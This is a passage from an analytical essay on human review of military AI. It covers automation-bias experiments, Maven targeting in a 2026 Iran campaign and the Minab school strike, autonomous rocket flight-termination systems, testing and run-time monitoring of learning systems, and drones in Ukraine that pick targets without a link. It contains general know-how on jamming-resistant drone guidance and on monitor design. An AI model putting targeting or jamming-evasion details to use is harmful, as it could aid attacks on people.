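In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 percent. A separate comparison in the paper gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, but a similar ratio. In that comparison, the cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The civilians' rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

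The cadets' reliance therefore depended on evidence of testing, as a commander would want. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets' training may not have been the reason. The cadets volunteered in return for a small course bonus, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when people had more experience of AI. They also did much better in the practice rounds, which had clear images and no time limit. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the young civilians and about 50 percent expected from guessing. In the nine-country sample, people with better practice scores changed their answers only slightly less often, so skill alone probably does not explain the gap.

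A reviewer's skill limits how many errors they can catch. Suppose a system labels 1,000 aircraft as hostile, but 50 are friendly. The table shows what happens if a reviewer ignores the label, judges each aircraft independently, and is equally accurate with friendly and hostile aircraft.

| Reviewer's own accuracy | Friendly aircraft saved (of 50) | Hostile aircraft wrongly rejected (of 950) | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
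| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% (young civilians) | 26 | 456 | 95% |
| 77% (cadets) | 38.5 | 218.5 | 85% |
| 95% (as good as the machine) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |

A reviewer as good as the cadets would catch 77 percent of the machine's errors but would be wrong in 85 percent of disagreements with it. Reviewers who keep track of this will learn to defer to the machine, and d will fall towards zero. Deferring would be sensible if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. The check is still worthwhile if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than about 5.7 times as harmful as sparing a hostile one. In that case, commanders have to tell reviewers to refuse when in doubt, and accept that most refusals will be mistaken.

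People may also be less alert in service than they were in the experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft task, about half of the advice was wrong. An operator whose system is wrong once in a thousand times has much less reason to keep looking for errors.

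### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. He adapted five levels of control from research on how people supervise machines, and judged each by whether it gives people a chance to think.

| Level | Who selects and who decides | Place of the human | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
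| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | In the loop | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | On the loop | Unacceptable |
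| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

Sharkey thus rejects one arrangement that meets the usual definition of a human in the loop. He argues that people under pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which favours whatever the computer suggests and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a fighter until somebody checks the surroundings and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

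The Cummings study supports Sharkey's worry about Level 3. It does not justify a ban by itself, because an operator misled by a few wrong recommendations might still make fewer mistakes overall than one working without the system. For Level 4, Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns, but the crew that destroyed the Tornado actively decided to fire, which is closer to Level 3.

In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, an arrangement missing from his list. The cadets then kept their own answer in 86 percent of the rounds with advice. Answering first may well protect against automation bias, but these experiments do not show that the order made a difference, because nobody saw the advice first.

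Level 1 can also fail. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Sharkey requires a commander to have full awareness of the situation, but a commander whose sources all agree may be unable to tell that he lacks it. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, though he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

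The evidence supports preferring Levels 1 and 2 to Level 3 when there is time and the machine may well be wrong, but it does not show that Level 3 is always unacceptable.

### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test whether AI could help direct aircraft and weapons faster in battle. In the second trial, held in Las Vegas that summer, six industry teams and one military team wrote software to match a weapon to an already identified target. The developers first watched crews do the matching unaided. At the end, crews with the software competed against crews without it.

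Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the programme, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An algorithm generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the unaided crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the algorithm's options were viable. Claude gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. He thought the two-week schedule had left too little time to build in checks, and expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

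The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, though, only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90 percent. Two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour.

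That is about 300 solutions per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes, about three times as long as the unaided crews took to come up with their own. But the crew needs only one valid option, and if 70 percent are valid, checking two at random will turn up at least one 91 percent of the time. Finding the best of the 300 is much harder, and a hurried crew would probably take the one the software ranked first. Sharkey warns about ranked lists for this reason.

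A crew can catch the cloud error fairly easily, because it can get the weather from another source. But neither account gives the share of bad options the crews caught, so the trial gives no estimate of d. Some users may also reject good advice. The War Zone mentions an earlier DARPA test in which a fighter pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help.

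### Target review in the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Unnamed officials in a Bloomberg investigation said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines many sources of intelligence in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that Maven can suggest targets and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

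The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that on 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. By his account, a person is in the loop for each attack, but he does not specify what that person examines. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether people reviewed AI output, and at what point, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

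The officials in the Bloomberg investigation said preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven condensed much of this work into minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison from before the war, in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the work saved was probably routine, such as moving data between programs. But people also notice contradictions while doing routine work, and a faster process gives them fewer chances to notice them.

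People have a reasonable chance of correcting Maven's errors when they look at the images themselves. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may have narrowed the gap.

Nobody can calculate the review time for each target from the officials' account, because they did not say how many people reviewed targets or how many hours they worked. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this is not the review time, since planners did at least part of the work before the war and several people could review targets at once.

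A congressional hearing on 16 September addressed the pace of AI targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented Central Command, so their testimony was informed criticism, not an inside account of how reviewers worked.

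Whether the warning holds depends on staffing as well as speed. If each of 1,000 targets needs an hour of review, 42 people would have to work for 24 hours without a break. At ten minutes per target, seven people could do it in the same time. A force can therefore keep up if it starts early or assigns enough reviewers, but it will fall behind if it proposes targets faster without adding reviewers.

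More review time does not help if the rules allow too many errors. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets proposed by Lavender, a program used in Gaza to find suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. A reviewer who applied those levels carefully would have approved much the same targets.

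### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including those of at least 123 children. Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, said 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

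There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

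The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed that the site had changed years before the strike, with walls and separate entrances by about 2017 and a football field and children's markings the following year.

The account of what went wrong inside the American military comes from unnamed officials. One told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Later reviews did not correct the database. The New York Times had reported that targeting officials used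 satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, unless the military's imagery was older or less detailed.

Cooper has confirmed that his forces used AI tools in the campaign. The officials in the Bloomberg investigation said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. If so, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Zee News notes there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

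In March, other officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor's sources took the same view. This is compatible with the later reports of over-reliance, because expecting a program to perform a check that it doesn't is also a human mistake. Such a strike can also happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

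The military has said little. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that American forces never target civilians. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI played a role. In May its head said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official cited by Egypt Independent said Central Command had received the findings in April but needed to look further because the failures went back years. In October The Straits Times reported plans to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the inquiry was continuing.

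If the officials' account is right, the reviewers mainly lacked independent information. The order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for checks, but another hour with the same database would probably not have exposed the error. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared older satellite photographs with current ones. Checking a recent image for a few minutes might have been enough to catch the mistake.

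Central Command had a team whose job included looking for civilians near targets, but none of its members reviewed the site, according to the officials in the Bloomberg investigation. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had cut this team from ten people to one, then restored a few posts for the Iran campaign.

Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody deliberately targeted a school, because the military did not take all feasible precautions. The 2019 note and the commercial images strengthen the argument that a better check was feasible. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's work.

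After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Either could raise d by giving reviewers information that the targeting database lacks. Reviewers would still need to know which sources the software had checked, or they might again take the lack of a warning as proof that a target was sound.

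## When testing can replace the human check: rocket range safety and learning systems

If reviewers often miss a machine's errors, one alternative is to make the machine reliable enough to work without review. The American armed forces have done this on their rocket launch ranges. For decades, an officer watched each rocket and could destroy it if it strayed towards people. On many launches, an onboard computer now does this job, and nobody can approve or stop its command to destroy the rocket.

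### From the officer's key to an onboard computer

A large rocket carries hundreds of tonnes of propellant, and one that turns the wrong way soon after launch could hit a town within minutes. Its builders fit explosive charges that can break open the propellant tanks. When these fire, the engines stop and the wreckage falls in an area the range has cleared.

Phipps describes the older procedure in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*. Tracking data showed the rocket's path to a mission flight control officer, who compared it with the planned path and the zones the range had to protect. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent a command to arm and fire its destruct charges. Colonel Pat Youngson, a safety chief at Cape Canaveral, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that this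 took a whole room of people. He called them "the man in the loop", who would "turn a key and destroy the rocket". Because the rocket's own guidance controlled the flight, they were on the loop for that part and in the loop only for the rocket's destruction.

The autonomous flight safety system makes the same comparison on board. *Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Simpson, 2010) describes a self-contained unit with redundant processors and redundant navigation sensors. Some sensors receive satellite signals, while others are inertial and measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal. Jamming affects the satellite receivers but not the inertial sensors. The inertial sensors' own errors build up slowly and can be detected by comparison with the satellite position.

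The processors use these data to repeatedly calculate where the rocket is and where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. They compare the results with rules that the range's analysts wrote before the flight. One rule might require the predicted impact point to stay east of a line off the coast, and another might require the rocket to reach a certain height by a certain time. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit fires the charges.

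The rules also have to cover a loss of navigation data. Under a typical rule, the rocket may continue for as long as it would need to reach a protected area, and is destroyed if the data have not returned by then. This resembles a drone's lost-link procedure, except that the last step is to destroy the vehicle.

The onboard unit also reacts faster. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which applies across American military test ranges, notes that the total delay includes the tracking equipment, the ground displays, the officer's reaction, the transmission and the equipment on the rocket. Most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second between the start of a command and its effect. A rocket moving at two kilometres a second covers 500 metres in that time. An officer who needs three seconds to react adds another six kilometres, so the range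 has to set its limits further from towns. These tighter limits rule out some flight paths and may mean destroying a rocket that could still have completed a useful mission.

Herman writes in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that the system gives "greater positive control" far downrange. It enforces the range's rules beyond the horizon, where ground antennas cannot reach, and it can follow several boosters at once as they return to land. But nobody can change the rules after lift-off, so this is not positive control in the usual sense. This limit matters little because commanders seldom get a new reason to spare or destroy a rocket during its few minutes of ascent. Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the unit that ran the range, told Herman that his staff still wrote the safety rules, so their work had moved to before the launch.

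### How the system won approval

NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* records a flight on a small research rocket at White Sands, New Mexico, in April 2006. Later versions flew on larger rockets without control of the destruct charges. A safety engineer told Phipps that SpaceX had flown several versions this way to refine the design. Range staff prepared a file of mission rules for each flight and afterwards analysed how the unit had used it. The range first relied on the system on 19 February 2017, when a Falcon 9 left the Kennedy Space Center with cargo for the International Space Station.

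The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, defines reliability in its draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) as terminating a flight when required and not terminating a good one. This is a smaller-scale version of the always/never dilemma of nuclear weapons. Since most rockets stay on course, passenger flights mainly show that the autonomous unit would not destroy a good rocket. To find out whether it would destroy a bad one, engineers have to simulate the bad flight. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires that the unit accept simulated tracking data while in its final flight configuration, so that testers can simulate a straying rocket on the ground.

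The council's standard, dated June 2025, requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. No single failure may disable the system, which must work independently of everything else on the rocket. The two duplicate units need separate power sources and cables, and engineers should mount them as far apart as they can, such as on opposite sides of the rocket. The software must not contain undocumented features, and an independent team has to verify it. Its designers must consider what happens if one bit of memory flips, if random data flood the processor, or if the voltage drops so low that the processor behaves unpredictably.

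The FAA sets stricter requirements for rockets whose failure could do more harm. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the rocket needs a highly reliable safety system. Between 0.01 and 0.001, a reliability of 0.9 with 95 percent confidence is enough under the draft, and below 0.001 the rocket needs no safety system. For example, if a rocket has a one in twenty chance of going astray and would then cause 0.02 casualties on average, the risk without a safety system is 0.001 casualties per launch, ten times the FAA's limit for the public as a whole. A system that works nine times in ten reduces the risk to the limit, and one that works 999 times in 1,000 reduces it to a hundredth of the limit.

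General John Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, wrote in November 2019 that all launches should be autonomous by the start of fiscal 2026 (October 2025), according to Defense Daily (2020). Inside Defense reported that certified launch companies were expected to switch by the end of 2023 and that missile test programmes were having more trouble. The June 2025 standard still sets requirements for both autonomous units and receivers that act on an officer's command, so it does not itself eliminate the officer's role.

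Two accidents show what an onboard computer can and cannot improve. In May 2017, safety officials in New Zealand ended the first flight of the Electron rocket because they had stopped receiving its data. Rocket Lab, the manufacturer, found that the rocket was flying normally and that a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment. An onboard unit would not have needed that equipment. In April 2023, the autonomous system on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, fired its charges after the rocket lost control, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The system was right to fire the charges, but they were apparently inadequate for a rocket of that size.

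### Why testing was enough

Engineers could not list every way a rocket can fail, but a fault such as a burst engine or an error in the guidance program endangers the public only if it puts the rocket in the wrong place or on the wrong path. The safety system measures position and path, so it can detect these effects without identifying the cause, even if the cause is unexpected. Engineers therefore have to trust only the small unit that monitors position and path, not the whole rocket.

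The rules are also explicit. If the limit is a line on the map, testers can place a simulated rocket just inside it and just outside it, and have good reason to expect the same behaviour further from the line on each side. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, makes the same point about anti-lock brakes. They pose no new problem for testers because they compare a few easily understood readings with fixed thresholds.

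Keeping the safety unit separate from the rocket's main computer limits how much software engineers have to trust. If the two shared a computer, a single fault might send the rocket off course and disable the unit at the same time, so engineers would have to trust all the guidance software as well.

Finally, the unit has a crude but safe response, which is to destroy the rocket. Destroying a good uncrewed rocket wastes a great deal of money but should hurt nobody, because the wreckage falls in a cleared area. The designers can therefore make the unit fairly quick to act, whereas a weapon that attacked whenever it was unsure would be intolerable.

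### What 3,000 clean trials would show

Suppose a system with an unknown failure rate p passes n independent trials without a failure. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce a run without failures only 5 percent of the time. For small p, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

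| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show by trials alone that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. The FAA's lower standard of 0.9 reliability would take only 29 trials without a failure.

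The Range Commanders Council counts its 0.999 reliability requirement as met if the design follows the standard, the components pass their tests and the whole system passes its checks before flight. The figure is therefore largely an engineering judgement about parts and design, rather than a rate measured over 3,000 launches, which nobody carries out to test a safety system.

Duplication makes the judgement more plausible. If failures were independent, two identical units that each work 97 percent of the time would both fail only 0.09 percent of the time, and testers can show 97 percent reliability with 99 trials without a failure. But if even one failure in twenty came from a cause that disabled both units, such as a software error, the two would fail together about 0.23 percent of the time and miss the reliability target. The risk of such shared failures is a good reason for the council's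 separate cables and software checks.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are representative, which is a bigger problem for weapons than for rockets. The system in the opening model meets an unexpected event in one engagement in 50 and mishandles half of these events. If the testers leave out all such events, the system may well pass 3,000 trials. In service it will fail in at least 10 of every 1,000 engagements, ten times the bound the trials seemed to establish.

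Even a fair sample can miss rare events. An event that occurs once in 10,000 engagements has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials. Repeating trials at the same sites can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred flights over each of 30 test sites make 3,000 flights, but if failures depend on the terrain, those flights provide little more evidence than 30 trials would.

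### Systems that learn from data

Engineers build a learning system by showing a program many examples, often millions, and letting it adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit them. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like. The system can therefore recognise things that no programmer could describe, but testers have no written rule to check, such as a line on a map.

Sparrow and colleagues call the resulting problem a state-space explosion. A state is one combination of the system's inputs, memory, surroundings and mission. For a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Most of these images are meaningless speckle, but testers cannot tell in advance which of the others the system will misread, since a small change in the image may change the answer. Sampling does not solve the problem,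 because testers do not know how often each situation will arise in service. Sparrow and colleagues think this is true even without an enemy. The dispute over the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative was about much the same difficulty with ordinary programs.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators later found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. A safety driver was on the loop, but she was looking at a phone and did not react in time.

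Sparrow and colleagues want testers to record what happens inside the system, because a count of accident-free miles would have missed this fault and even a count of accidents would not have explained it. Testers need to know whether the system failed to perceive an object, reasoned wrongly about it, or chose a bad response, since each failure needs a different repair. The study proposes replacing exhaustive testing with an assurance argument, which combines design analysis, simulation and trials into a case that the system is dependable. As a precedent, the Pentagon fields systems that contain explosives after analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure at below one in a million or one in ten million, although no programme could run the millions of trials needed to confirm that directly.

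An assurance argument for a trained program has a weaker foundation than one for explosives. Explosives analysts can rely on well-understood chemistry and physics, but no comparable theory predicts which images a trained program will misread.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) accepts much of this diagnosis. It warns that nobody knows how "black box" components, whose workings testers cannot inspect, will perform in untested situations, and that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its remedies include repeated testing during development, trials in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system, and continued testing after the armed forces have accepted it.

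The guidebook is advisory. It also excludes tools that help people make decisions but take no physical action themselves. It therefore covers a drone that finds its own target but apparently not the Maven software used in the Iran campaign.

### Rules about what a system must not do

Testers may be able to check that a learning system never does certain things, even if they cannot check everything it might do. Fasano and Silva (2026) develop this idea for undersea drones, which often work beyond radio range, in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Specifications usually list what a system must do, and Fasano and Silva want them to include "negative requirements" as well, which are things the system must not do under any conditions. They would derive these from known hazards and from policy, and trace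 each one to the part of the design that enforces it.

A separate program, the "sidecar", would keep the drone within the fixed limits however often engineers change the mission software. The thesis applies the scheme on paper to a representative undersea programme. It includes no algorithm tests or performance figures.

Engineers have used related designs for years, called run-time assurance, which the Pentagon's guidebook also lists among its methods. A complex controller runs the vehicle while a simple monitor checks whether it is about to break a limit. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified thoroughly. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with such a system to monitor the human pilot's flying. It predicts a collision with the ground and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment.

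The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres a second must not cross a border, and the backup steers it away in a level turn at a 45-degree bank. If the drone is flying straight at the border, it needs about 255 metres to turn. If the monitor takes a second to react and the drone's measured position may be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor has to hand control to the backup at least 325 metres from the border. Testers can verify this calculation for every speed and wind they care about without knowing anything about the program that flew the drone there.

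This works for limits that the monitor can measure, such as position, speed, time, or the number of weapons released. A monitor for the rule "do not attack civilians" would have to recognise civilians, which is the ability that made the main system hard to test. It could enforce a substitute, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of any school on a list. In Minab, however, the targeting database did not show the school, so a monitor that relied on that database would also have approved the strike.

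Independence is harder to achieve in software than on a rocket. If the sidecar runs on the same computer as the mission program, a hardware fault may stop both. If it also reads the same satellite receiver, false signals will give both the wrong position, and the drone may cross the border while the sidecar still places it inside. The rocket standard's requirements for separate power, cables and navigation would deal with much of this, but the added weight may be too much for a small drone.

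The backup also needs a safe action to take. A drone looking for targets can usually hold its fire and return to base, but a Patriot battery under missile attack has no safe fallback, because holding fire lets the missile through. Run-time assurance therefore suits attacks that can be delayed better than last-second defence.

### What an update does to earlier tests

Test evidence applies only to the version tested. The Range Commanders Council requires any change to approved safety software to go through the same independent verification as the original, and the range must approve the change before production continues. Even unchanged hardware must qualify again if its factory moves or production stops for more than three years. For most batteries the limit is one year.

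Such rules suit equipment that rarely changes. A learning system may change every few weeks, as engineers add examples of new vehicles or new camouflage. With an ordinary program, engineers can often show that a repair to one part does not affect the rest, so most of the earlier test evidence still applies. But retraining may alter every parameter in a learning system, and its average performance can improve while its results on particular images get worse.

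Suppose an update cuts the errors from ten per thousand to five, but three of the five are new. The system is better, but operators who had learned its old weaknesses now watch for several errors that no longer occur and miss three they have never seen. Updates also limit how much testing each version gets. A team that runs ten trials a day needs 300 days to complete 3,000. If the system is updated monthly, the team can run only about 300 trials on each version, enough to show only that the failure rate is below about one in 100.

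Simulation is faster, and testers can rerun every earlier trial on each new version to catch old errors that return. Simulated trials cannot reveal situations that the simulation leaves out, and a program that engineers have adjusted until it passes a fixed set of trials may do worse in other situations.

Fasano and Silva's approach partly solves this problem, because its limits stay the same when the mission program changes. Testers can check each new version against the same list, and the evidence for an unchanged monitor remains largely valid, though the evidence about target recognition does not. The hardest case is a system that keeps learning after it enters service, because each unit may end up different. Sparrow and colleagues warn that even predicting what states such a system could reach is difficult.

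### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, the engineer behind the Tomahawk experiment and a former Navy fighter pilot, proposed in 2019 that governments debating autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control". People who must decide in seconds, with poor information, make many mistakes, so a person at the moment of firing may contribute little. In her view, the important human work comes earlier, when experts show through rigorous, objective testing that a weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. She did not think the machine vision of the day could pass such a test.

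Her standard is easier to meet than perfection. If people make ten wrong attacks in 1,000, a weapon needs about 300 trials without an error to show that it does better. But a weapon that makes only five wrong attacks in 1,000 has just a 22 percent chance of passing that test. A fair test would allow some errors and need many more trials. It would also have to measure people under the same conditions, and nobody has reliable figures for how often soldiers attack the wrong target in combat.

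The proposal suits rocket safety very well. The range certified the rules, the hardware and the software, and then removed the officer. The chief objection to extending it to weapons is that certifiers cannot foresee what an adversary will do. Nobody on a launch range is studying the safety system to defeat it. In war, an enemy who captures one drone can test it as many times as the original testers did, looking for a single failure to reproduce across the battlefield. The 3/n bound gives no protection against this because it applies only to situations drawn at random, and the enemy chooses them deliberately.

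Testers can act as the enemy beforehand, as the Pentagon's guidebook recommends. That will remove the easier tricks, but a clean result shows only that one team found no others in the time it had.

A decoy that fools the sensors will usually fool the operator too, so the objection does not necessarily favour a human check. People are more useful for stopping later attacks once a pattern of errors has appeared. Cummings held that people belong in the loop where uncertainty is likely, which fits a narrower form of her proposal. Under that form, a certificate could name the targets, area and period for which the tests are good evidence, and lapse when the enemy changes methods.

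Someone would then have to watch for that change and have the authority to withdraw the certificate, so the scheme would work only as well as the Pentagon's oversight of its AI projects. That person would be strongly tempted to wait, because withdrawing a weapon in the middle of a battle could lose the battle, whereas grounding a rocket only loses a range some launch dates. The first signs of a new enemy trick will also usually be too few to prove anything.

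## Drones that attack without a link in the Ukraine war

In the Ukraine war, both sides have begun to drop the human check, largely because it needs a radio link that jamming often cuts. They have done so with much less evidence than the American launch ranges had, which removed the safety officer only after the onboard unit had flown for years without control of the destruct charges.

### From remote piloting to onboard guidance

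Most small attack drones used earlier in the war needed a pilot for the whole flight. The pilot watched the drone's camera feed and steered by radio until impact. A jammer defeats such a drone by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The radio link is usually least reliable in the last few hundred metres, because the drone is close to the enemy's jammer, far from its pilot, and often so low that hills or buildings block the signal.

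Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), published in January, describes a shift over the previous year towards drones that resist jamming and can finish an attack without the pilot. One is the Bumblebee, made by Swift Beat, which is owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that the Bumblebee's software helps to pick out a target, locks on to it and steers the drone to impact, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot.

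Onboard software can take over three different jobs, and only the last of them removes the person from the choice of target.

Some drones can navigate without satellite signals, which are faint and therefore easy to jam. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, compares the view from its camera with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably a response to Ukrainian jamming, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Resistance to jamming does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, as Outlook India points out. A drone that navigates this way can still wait for an operator to approve the target.

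The second job is homing on a target that a person has chosen. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones, used against Russian attack drones, work similarly. An operator selects the target and gives the command, and then the software takes over. The human is in the loop when the target is chosen, but cannot intervene in the last seconds of flight if the link has failed.

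The third job is choosing the target. People send the drone to an area, and the software looks for anything that matches a category it has learned, such as a military truck, and attacks it. With no link, nobody can approve or stop the attack, so the human is out of the loop once the search begins.

The second and third jobs carry very different risks. If a drone locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can stop it for the 25 seconds it takes to reach the target. If an approved attack has a 1 percent chance of becoming wrong every ten minutes, as in the earlier example of aircraft that lost their links, the chance over 25 seconds is about 0.04 percent. Letting the drone continue is the better choice unless a wrong attack is more than about 2,400 times as harmful as a missed right one. A loss of integrity is more likely in those seconds, for instance if the tracker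 slips from a tank to a car passing in front of it. When a drone searches for a target itself, nobody has approved the target, so whether it attacks the right thing depends on how well the software recognises what it sees.

### The claim about Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had done the third job in combat and killed Russian soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy.

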